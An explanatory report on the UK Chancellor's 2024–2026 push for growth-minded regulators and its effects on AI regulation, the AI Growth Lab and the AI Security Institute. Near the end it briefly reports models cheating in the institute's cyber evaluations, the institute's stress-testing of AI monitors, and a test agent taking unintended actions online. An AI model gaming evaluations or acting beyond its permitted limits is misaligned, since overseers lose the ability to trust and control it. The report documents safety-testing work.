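# Rachel Reeves's growth drive for regulators and its effect on UK AI regulation

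## What did Rachel Reeves ask of Britain's regulators?

Rachel Reeves was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026, according to her official biography, *The Rt Hon Rachel Reeves MP*. From late 2024 she campaigned with the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to make Britain's regulators support investment and growth. This growth drive covered the regulators of water, banks, aviation, medicines and much else. AI was a small part of it, but Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI mostly to these same regulators, so pressure on them can also affect how the country governs AI.

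### The Chancellor, the regulators and AI

The Chancellor runs the Treasury and controls taxation, borrowing and public spending. The government's description of the post, *Chancellor of the Exchequer*, also includes growth and productivity, with work across government on innovation, new technologies and competition. A Chancellor has more influence than direct control over those subjects, because most regulators answer to another "sponsor" department and AI policy belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

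Parliament creates most regulators by statute and sets their duties and powers. The regulators then decide individual cases themselves, so that a company's licence or merger depends on the law and not on its standing with ministers. Some regulators are more independent than others, but ministers can influence all of them by choosing chairs, writing guidance and proposing new laws.

Many regulators also work under the growth duty, which legally requires them to consider economic growth but not to put it first. Financial regulators have their own growth objective, which is secondary. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its head, Woods (2025), told ministers in a letter that the PRA's primary objectives are sound firms and protected policyholders, and that since August 2023 it has also had a secondary objective to facilitate competitiveness and growth.

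Under sector-based AI regulation, existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, the data protection regulator with AI that uses personal data, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This approach suits particular uses of AI better than it suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can be used in all those fields but are not specific to any of them. The government had promised a separate law on the few companies that develop these models but had not introduced one by December 2026. The AI Security Institute, the state body that tests the models, is not a regulator.

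Reeves lost her post when Labour changed its leader. Starmer resigned two years after a landslide election victory, and Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* (Lawless, 2026) reports that Burnham replaced Reeves with John Healey, a former defence secretary. Burnham also abolished DSIT. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Reynolds as head of a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, so one of the three ministers who had led the growth drive had an even wider brief under Burnham.

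### From Mansion House to the competition authority

In her first Mansion House speech to the City of London, on 14 November 2024, Reeves argued that governments had been right to tighten the rules after the global financial crisis, but that the result was a system that tried to eliminate risk-taking (Reeves, 2024, *Mansion House 2024 speech*). She said the UK had been "regulating for risk, but not regulating for growth". She announced new growth-focused remit letters, which tell financial regulators what the government expects of them, and promised to review the guidance that ministers give to the competition authority and other major regulators. These steps did not change the law. The previous government had already legislated for the secondary growth objectives, with Labour's support.

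On Christmas Eve the campaign moved beyond finance when Starmer, Reeves and Reynolds wrote jointly to 17 regulators on the prime minister's letterhead. In the aviation regulator's copy, 10 Downing Street's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2024), they asked for five measurable commitments or changes that the regulator could make in the next year "within a tolerable level of risk", but did not define "tolerable". Replies were due by 16 January, 23 days later. In return, the ministers offered to look at anything that stood in a regulator's way, including legislation and conflicting objectives. They also wrote that they respected regulators' independence.

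The 17 bodies employed 36,000 people and spent £5.4bn a year, according to the UK government's *A New Approach to Ensure Regulators and Regulation Support Growth*, which later came out of this exercise. They included the regulators of data protection, communications, competition, medicines, workplace safety and financial conduct. Much of sector-based AI regulation depends on these regulators. The AI Security Institute was not one of the 17.

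Reeves and Reynolds met a first group of regulators' chief executives at the Treasury on 16 January 2025. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor calls on watchdog bosses to tear down regulatory barriers*, the regulators accepted that they had a part in growth but said they had to balance it with their other legal responsibilities. Reeves answered that those responsibilities had built up over time and that she would make time for legislation where they needed it. She called some proposals promising but wanted more ambition and less of what she considered an excessive focus on risk.

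Five days later, the government named Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), replacing Marcus Bokkerink. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), Bokkerink resigned and Reynolds accepted the resignation. The department also presented the appointment as following from the regulators' meeting. Speaking in Davos within hours, Reeves stressed that regulators were independent and that Bokkerink had decided to go, but she added that he had seen it was time to "make way for somebody who does share the mission", as quoted in Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025).

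Retail Week reported more bluntly that ministers had ousted Bokkerink because the CMA had not convinced them that it was focused enough on growth. The law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*, a note on Gurr's later permanent appointment, that Bokkerink is "widely believed to have been forced to resign". Formally, he resigned, and Reynolds, not Reeves, handled his departure. The heads of the other 16 regulators could still have taken the timing as a warning. As he left, Bokkerink warned about competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

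### The Financial Conduct Authority's bargain

Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), replied on the day of the deadline with a long list of reforms. In the FCA's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), he also set a condition, telling the ministers it was "crucial" that they accept greater risk-taking by the FCA.

A regulator that checks less, or approves faster, will miss some harm. If ministers and MPs then blame it for every failure, it will go back to checking everything. Rathi therefore wanted an "enduring" acceptance, from Parliament as well as the government, that there would be failures. He suggested "metrics for tolerable failures", presumably meaning an agreed measure of how much could go wrong before anyone treated it as a scandal. For example, the FCA would start to simplify its mortgage lending rules and open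 a discussion about how many more defaults the country would accept in exchange for wider access to loans. With government support, it could also relax anti-money-laundering identity checks on small transactions.

In the letter's one line about AI, Rathi wrote that the FCA would "avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks", which is the sector-based approach to AI regulation. He listed this among the FCA's existing plans for 2025, separately from the steps where it would now "go further", so it is poor evidence that the growth drive changed the FCA's position on AI.

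Woods, writing for the PRA a day earlier, also offered reforms but did not ask for similar tolerance of failure. He noted that the ministers' letter mainly concerned the PRA's secondary objectives, and that stability was itself a basis for growth. He also counted around 25 further principles to which the PRA must "have regard" when it makes rules, and proposed reducing their number.

Rathi's bargain called for ministers to allow for failures, but that allowance is hard to find in what followed. Two months later the UK government set out four other purposes for its new performance reviews of regulators: to hold them to account for their duties and steers, to hold them to account for cutting administrative costs, to monitor their service to business, and to align them better with ministers.

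### The Regulation Action Plan

Reeves published the government's Regulation Action Plan on 17 March 2025. It set out an action for each of three complaints by businesses: that regulation was too complex and duplicative, that regulators were unpredictable, and that the whole system had become too risk averse.

To reduce complexity, the government promised to cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25% by the end of the Parliament, which can run until 2029, and to merge or abolish some regulators. Reeves (2025) told Parliament in *New Approach to Ensure Regulations and Regulators Support Growth* that Starmer had committed to the 25% cut the week before. Administrative costs come from tasks like filling in forms and reporting, so they include a factory's paperwork about a safer machine but not its spending on the machine itself.

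To reduce uncertainty, the government promised regulators fewer and clearer duties and asked them to publish deadlines for their decisions. It introduced the performance reviews to counter risk aversion. The same part of the plan includes a short passage on AI and the work of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new technologies.

An annex listed the regulators' pledges, which they were to carry out within 12 months. Most were about speed and service. The Environment Agency would send its responses on planning applications within 21 days, and the FCA would give every firm in its testing scheme a dedicated case officer. A few affected the regulators' protective work more directly. Natural England, the conservation regulator, promised to raise its "risk appetite", and the data protection regulator promised to relax its enforcement of consent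 rules for some online advertising.

### The £70bn estimate

To show the size of the problem, the UK government wrote that red tape could cost as much as 3–4% of GDP, or around £70bn. A footnote gives the derivation. In 2005 an official task force took Dutch and American studies which suggested that regulation in total costs an economy 10–12% of GDP, and that 30% of this cost is administrative. It assumed that the same held for Britain:

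- 30% of 10% of GDP is 3% of GDP.
- 30% of 12% of GDP is 3.6% of GDP.

The government then applied these shares to GDP in 2023. The headline cost of £70bn is 3% of an economy of about £2.3 trillion, so it matches the lower end of the range.

In the footnote, the government also cautioned that the study was 20 years old, that countries might differ a great deal, and that the calculation works only if the old relationship still holds. It called the result the best estimate available, but admitted elsewhere in the plan that it had no robust understanding of what regulation costs businesses in total. The estimate counts the cost of paperwork but not the harm that the paperwork helps to prevent.

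Seven months later, HM Treasury's *Regulation Action Plan* (2025), a progress update from October, gave a better estimate of the administrative burden. It used a survey of businesses to put the figure at £22.4bn a year, less than a third of £70bn. The new baseline excludes the taxes and duties that the tax authority administers, which may explain part of the gap, but the £70bn used to launch the plan still looks far too high. A quarter of the new figure, £5.6bn, became the target.

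### What the government delivered

Reeves was not satisfied with the early results. In July 2025, she said in *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2025 speech* (Reeves, 2025) that regulation in too many areas was still "a boot on the neck of businesses", and she urged regulators outside finance to follow the example of financial regulators.

In the October update, HM Treasury listed savings individually, without a total. They add up to a little over £1.5bn a year. The largest, at more than £500m, depended on businesses widely adopting digital identity checks. Others came from planning reform (£272m), a shared digital map of underground pipes and cables (£185m) and lighter company reporting. Some of these were forecasts for changes the government had not yet made.

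The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), published in the month Reeves left office, gave the next count. As of May 2026, regulators had completed 30 of their 61 commitments and were on track with 25; the other six were in neither group. The government had identified £2.6bn of gross annual savings, or £2bn after subtracting £0.6bn of new burdens. It had delivered £1.5bn of that £2bn, about 26% of its £5.6bn target. It described itself as over a third of the way to the target, which is true only if the savings still to come are included.

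These figures track activity and paperwork, so they do not show whether the plan raised investment or growth. The report's evidence on how businesses regard their regulators came from a 2024 survey, which predates the plan.

### What regulators had to obey

Most of the growth drive's tools had no legal force. A regulator could legally have ignored the speech, the December letter, the January meeting, the pledges and the public dashboard on which ministers now display each regulator's performance. Remit letters and strategic steers carry more weight because regulators are expected to take them into account, but regulators still make the decisions.

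The law requires a regulator to carry out its core duties and, where the growth duty applies, to consider growth. Ministers also have the power to direct some regulators. The environment secretary was ready to use his to make four environmental agencies work with a single lead regulator on major projects. Ministers can also use their power of appointment to change a regulator's leadership without amending the law that governs it, as happened at the CMA.

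By October 2025, HM Treasury had announced that it would reform the growth duty so that regulators "must consider and promote growth". It planned to do this through a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would set a clearer legal obligation, give ministerial steers a statutory basis, and add reporting requirements. In July 2026 the government was still describing the bill as upcoming. Reeves therefore left office before the stronger duty became law, and regulators' protective duties had the same legal standing as when she arrived.

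### The criticism

Critics objected as soon as news of the December letter came out. Mitchell reported in *Starmer throws down gauntlet to watchdogs to cut red tape* that Prem Sikka, a Labour member of the House of Lords, called it "a race to the bottom at the expense of consumer rights" that would allow predatory practices. Naomi Smith of Best for Britain, which campaigns for closer ties with the EU, also called it a "race to the bottom" and argued that the real barriers to growth came from the Brexit deal.

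A government spokesperson replied that "regulating for growth instead of just risk" was essential and that the aim was to stop regulation from unnecessarily holding back investment. The UK government went further in its plan, saying that well-designed regulation can both protect consumers and support growth.

That reply is fair for much of the programme, since nobody is less safe because a company files one report instead of two. It is weaker where a regulator accepts more risk in exchange for speed or access, as with mortgage lending. The best evidence there comes from the FCA, which agreed to take part and told ministers in its January letter that it "will not stop all harm".

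## What did the growth drive change for companies that build or use AI?

By December 2026 the growth drive had brought AI companies more advice, a few supervised trials and a promise that they would be able to test products under relaxed rules. That promise depended on a new Act that Parliament had not yet passed. The growth drive had so far made little change to the law on AI.

### The AI section of the plan

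The Regulation Action Plan's section on AI is a single paragraph, number 35, though the plan also mentions AI under healthcare and in some regulators' pledges. In that paragraph, the UK government called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised that departments would work out what AI skills their regulators would need and give them "clear strategic direction on the importance of promoting safe AI innovation".

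Both promises came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and adoption that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Paragraph 35 linked them to the Treasury's programme. Under the same plan, ministers review whether regulators follow the government's steers, which would now include any steer on AI.

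The paragraph addresses departments and regulators, and it neither creates nor removes duties for AI developers. The word "safe" appears twice, but the government did not name any risk from AI, mention jobs, or explain what a regulator should do when a safer product would also be a slower one.

The plan Reeves published argues on economic grounds that good regulation speeds up AI adoption and bad regulation holds it back. The Treasury said almost nothing about AI safety, but DSIT was responsible for that policy, so the omission is weaker evidence of indifference than it would have been from the technology secretary.

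### An office that persuades

The government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) inside DSIT in October 2024, and David Willetts, a former Conservative science minister, became its first chair. It tries to remove obstacles to new products and change regulators' attitudes to innovation. It has to persuade regulators, because it cannot overrule them or suspend rules.

The results by July 2026 were modest, and it is hard to tell how many of them the growth drive caused. The UK government reported that the first drone deliveries direct to consumers had begun in Darlington in May, "since RIO [the Regulatory Innovation Office] engaged" with the aviation regulator, but that wording indicates timing more than cause. Much of the rest was guidance, some of it not yet published, such as an online guide to the rules for farm robots due in early 2027.

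In healthcare, the RIO supported the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA. A group of companies works with the MHRA to find out where the rules for medical devices are hard to apply to AI. The MHRA can then tell later applicants what evidence to bring, so that more of them get their submissions right first time. The March 2025 plan announced the Airlock's second year, so the growth drive extended an existing scheme. The MHRA has since received £3.6m for it over three years.

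### What individual regulators promised

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, made the most significant AI pledges in the plan's annex. One was a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, in which a computer makes decisions about people without a human. Such a code explains existing law without adding to it, but courts must take it into account where relevant. A company deciding whether it may train a model on customer records would get a firmer answer from the code than from ordinary guidance.

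The ICO also promised to pilot an extension of its sandbox in which organisations could test "data-driven innovations" under its supervision, with exemptions from specific requirements. This went further than the code because it involved setting rules aside. The UK government hoped the code and the pilot together would attract AI developers who wanted to test their ideas in Britain before entering the European market.

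By July 2026 the Health and Safety Executive had also agreed to publish guidance on how workplace safety law applies to AI and robots. For companies that build large models, the most valuable help may have come from regulators with no particular expertise in AI. The energy regulator, Ofgem, was to speed up electricity connections for data centres, and the Environment Agency was to simplify the rules for their back-up power. The government wanted at least 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030.

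### AI in finance

The FCA told ministers in January 2025 that it would rely on existing rules for AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised this approach in a January 2026 report on AI in financial services. It noted that more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, and concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

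The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. It also wanted AI-specific stress tests, which show how firms would cope with a shock. It did not ask for a new AI law.

The guidance would serve growth as well as safety, since a bank that does not know who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes has a reason not to use one. The stress tests are harder to fit into the growth drive because they take up regulators' and firms' time, and a count of administrative savings would not include the benefit of preventing a crisis.

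### The AI Growth Lab

A regulator can often relax its own rules for a trial, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026), by the law firm RPC, notes that existing regulators' sandboxes often cannot override statutory rules. If a product falls under several regulators, one may agree to a trial and another may not.

On 21 October 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox covering the whole economy, as an answer to both problems (Computer Weekly, *Government to launch AI sandbox scheme*). DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), says the lab is aimed at AI products and services "that current regulation hinders". It accepts that much existing law still works for AI, but argues that many laws "needlessly assume activity will be undertaken by a person not AI" (quoted in IAPP, *The potential and perils of the UK's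 AI Growth Labs proposal*).

The version that opened first, an advisory AI Growth Lab, was much weaker. Reeves launched it at the government's AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026 and said that legislation for the full version would follow in the autumn, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*. The advisory Lab started with legal services, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the ICO take part. Of these four, only the ICO was among the 17 regulators that received the ministers' letter of December 2024.

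"Sandbox" overstates what this scheme offers, because it does not relax any rules. The UK government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, states that legal requirements "will remain the same" and that taking part does not amount to approval. Participants also get no money, no "safe harbour" (protection from enforcement while they test) and no letters of comfort, according to the government's application page, *AI Growth Lab*.

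Applications were open from 3 August to 27 September. The first group would have around 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026). Work was due to start on 2 November, so by early December the Lab could have run for about a month at most.

### A law firm with a box of old files

In one case from the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, a large law firm and a technology company are building an AI tool for work such as house sales and family law. They want the tool to draw on the firm's client files, including letters and transaction records, and they may want to train it on those files.

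The firm has read each regulator's guidance but still cannot tell how the requirements fit together. The Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees its solicitors' duty of confidentiality to clients, and its conveyancing work may involve the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. The ICO oversees how it handles the personal data in its client files. Outside the Lab, the firm would have to question each regulator separately and might get inconsistent answers.

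Inside the Lab, the three regulators discuss the proposal together and agree how their requirements and timetables fit. The firm still has to comply with all of them. If the law does not allow the firm to train the tool on a client's divorce papers, the Lab cannot give it permission, but the firm finds that out sooner and from all three regulators at once.

Garfield.Law, another of the real cases, uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, supervised by a solicitor who remains fully accountable. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it before the Lab existed, once the firm had built in controls against inaccurate outputs and agreed to monitoring. The government used it to show that firms sometimes assume the rules are stricter than they are. This is a good argument for an advice service but a weaker one for new powers to relax the rules,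 at least in legal services, where an unusually ambitious AI firm was authorised without them.

### How a statutory sandbox would work

Some products need a change in the law. For example, the government wants to create "a clear, lawful route" to market for small delivery robots that drive along pavements, and a regulator's advice cannot provide one. The statutory version of the Lab is for cases like this. The government has not settled every detail, but its proposals imply roughly the following sequence.

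1. **Selection.** Ministers choose a sector or a problem, and companies apply with a product that present rules obstruct. The UK government said that the first AI Growth Labs would favour uses with the most "strategic value for the UK".
2. **Relaxation.** The company gets a temporary change to particular rules. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra described these changes as "time-limited" and "closely supervised".
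3. **Red lines.** Some rules stay in force whatever the company asks for. The law firm Wiggin explains that the legislation itself would specify them.
4. **Live testing.** The company offers the product to real customers, or uses it in a real workplace, while regulators monitor the results.
5. **The end of the trial.** The exemption runs out. If the trial went well, the government could change the rules for everyone, through new guidance, a code of practice or a change in the law, as set out in techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body.

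The government has said that local leaders would decide on delivery robot services in their area, while national government would make sure that the robots were safe by design. It also promised that the trial would protect disabled people, who are most affected by blocked pavements.

Wiggin notes that, in the last step, some changes could become permanent through secondary legislation. Ministers make this legislation under powers in an existing Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it. A small trial could therefore lead to a lasting change in the law with much less debate than an ordinary bill would get.

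### The bill and the new Chancellor

The sandbox powers are part of the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would also strengthen the growth duty. The government announced its plan for the bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, and UK Parliament (2026) included it in the official list of bills published the next day. The powers would cover the whole economy, and their uses would include the AI Growth Lab, uncrewed ships and new medical devices.

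John Healey kept the powers when he replaced Reeves in July. In a speech on 7 September, he said they would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). His examples were medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous ships. Most of these rely on AI, but his examples did not include the AI Growth Lab.

As far as the public record shows, the bill did not appear that autumn. On 25 November, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described it as "proposed". The same article covers Healey's main addition to the growth drive, which was to restore the Better Regulation Executive in his October Budget. This central unit presses departments to cut red tape, and William Sargent, who chaired it from 2005 to 2009, returned to lead it.

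Healey also kept the 25% target for administrative costs. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, had proposed going much further that month. They wanted the government to count what businesses spend on doing what rules require, as well as on paperwork, and to hold the total flat across the Parliament. Under that system, the cost of a new rule requiring companies to test an AI product before release would have to be offset by savings elsewhere.

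### Which rules are untouchable?

Most of the argument was about the AI Growth Lab's red lines. In its call for evidence, DSIT suggested consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property as red lines, according to *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, an appeal for volunteers to help answer the consultation. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) welcomed the protection for employment law. The consumer group Which? (2025) endorsed the idea of a cross-sector lab.

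"Safety provisions" is the difficult entry on the list because many of the rules that slow down AI products in medicine and transport are there for safety. Unless ministers can relax some of those rules, the sandbox will have little to offer a company with a diagnostic tool or a delivery robot, but if they can, safety provisions are less protected than the list states.

In the House of Lords on 26 March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked the government to confirm that safety obligations would be among the rules that the Lab could never modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lloyd replied that the powers would come with "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", but she did not confirm that the Lab could never modify safety rules. Such safeguards could still let a company operate under a weaker rule while a regulator watches closely.

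The academic programme Responsible AI UK thought a shared sandbox could help regulators coordinate and stop companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator. But it objected that the proposal gave no meaningful role to the people companies would test their products on, even though the trials might relax rules that protect those people.

In the same Lords debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond praised the Lab and asked for a single AI bill in place of piecemeal laws. Lloyd answered that the government preferred to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath then asked about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and argued that the danger of losing control of them required some legislation. Lloyd said that the Lab was separate from that question, and she pointed to the AI Security Institute, which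 is not a regulator, for advice on those risks.

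## Why was the AI Safety Institute renamed, and what changed?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on crime. Otherwise the institute kept testing frontier AI, with more staff and later more money. The change did not fix a weakness the institute has had from the start. It can test a model before release only if the company agrees.

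### Testing by agreement

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023, making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute has three jobs: to understand what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, to help developers make models more secure before release, and to give ministers independent evidence.

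In a pre-release test, a company gives the institute early access to a model. Researchers measure what the model can do, examine its safeguards and suggest fixes. The company then decides what to change and when to release.

One of these tests made the institute widely known. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic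 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The institute does this work without legal powers, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

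Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the arrangement works. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and he gave the same figure six months later, according to Parallel Parliament. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models before release, he replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament). So if a company skips a test without saying so, the public will probably learn of it from a journalist or not at all. In 2024, before the institute was renamed, MPs were already worried about reports that some developers had not given it the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly.

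### From Paris to Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a month before Reeves published the Regulation Action Plan. Days before his announcement, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the United States ostensibly objected to excessive regulation, although many observers had expected the Trump administration to reject the passages on inclusive AI anyway. Britain's refusal was more surprising. The government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security.

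The UK government announced the new name in a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It reasoned that a stronger institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", and that this uptake would bring growth. That winter, ministers were telling regulators to be less cautious for the sake of growth, but in the case of AI they expected more safety testing to help growth.

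The government gave priority to the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and would study the use of AI to make images of child abuse as one of its first subjects. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

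The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. The government hoped for similar deals with other developers. Meyer notes that neither side mentioned any financial terms. Ministers were therefore seeking Anthropic's help with growth while their own institute tested the company's models and depended on the company's goodwill to do so. There is no sign that this softened the tests, but it gave the government an obvious reason to avoid a public quarrel with Anthropic.

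### A narrower remit or a new label?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that "it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern". He warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some that the government had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute.

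The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told the Commons that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

That was not quite right, because under Sunak the institute was also meant to study whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, for example in emergency services, and it had invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would instead deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. Birtwistle's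 criticism holds on this point, because neither is the same as having a well-staffed public body look for bias in frontier AI before release.

Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI escaping human control, but this second fear has held up less well. In the same letter, Kyle cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the oversight and control of highly capable systems among the fund's subjects.

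The institute's later publications also suggest this. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, and described how it stress-tests the monitors that AI companies use internally. It still tracked what attackers could do with AI. It found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In May it had estimated that, from late 2024 onwards, frontier models could reliably handle cyber tasks twice as long with every five months that passed.

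In the summer of 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had taken actions the testers did not intend. The agent had internet access by design. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped all the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and that it was tightening its limits on internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Losing control of a test is awkward for a safety body, but the episode also suggests that the institute was working on the kind of risk that critics in 2025 thought it had abandoned.

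The institute had also grown, from just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, to over a hundred technical experts in October 2026, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The two categories may not match exactly, but the number seems to have roughly tripled. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

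### A signal to Washington?

Meyer interpreted the new name as part of a British strategy of aligning with Donald Trump. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but the interpretation is reasonable. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Days later, Britain removed "safety" from the institute's name and disowned work on bias, a subject that Trump's administration disliked. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without mitigating its risks.

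If ministers hoped the new name would protect the institute's access to American models, it worked for a while at best. The institute got Mythos in April 2026, and over the summer it published a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart. But by June, access depended on much more than the institute's name. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

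### The model that the institute did not test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the institute the model beforehand, although it had given comparable American organisations access. According to The Next Web, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it more narrowly as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, which is the safer claim given the complaints of 2024.

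Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. The government did not criticise the company, which faced no penalty because no British law required it to submit the model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that the institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

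People outside government were more critical. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "is unserious".

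The next few weeks seemed to support McBride. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. This time there was an explanation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review the models first. By 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) was citing reports that the White House had dropped its block on British testing.

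The institute was also slow to respond to Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

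By December, relations with the companies looked normal again, at least officially. In the parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the Conservative MP David Reed on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", but did not say whether it tests all of them.

### The extra £120m

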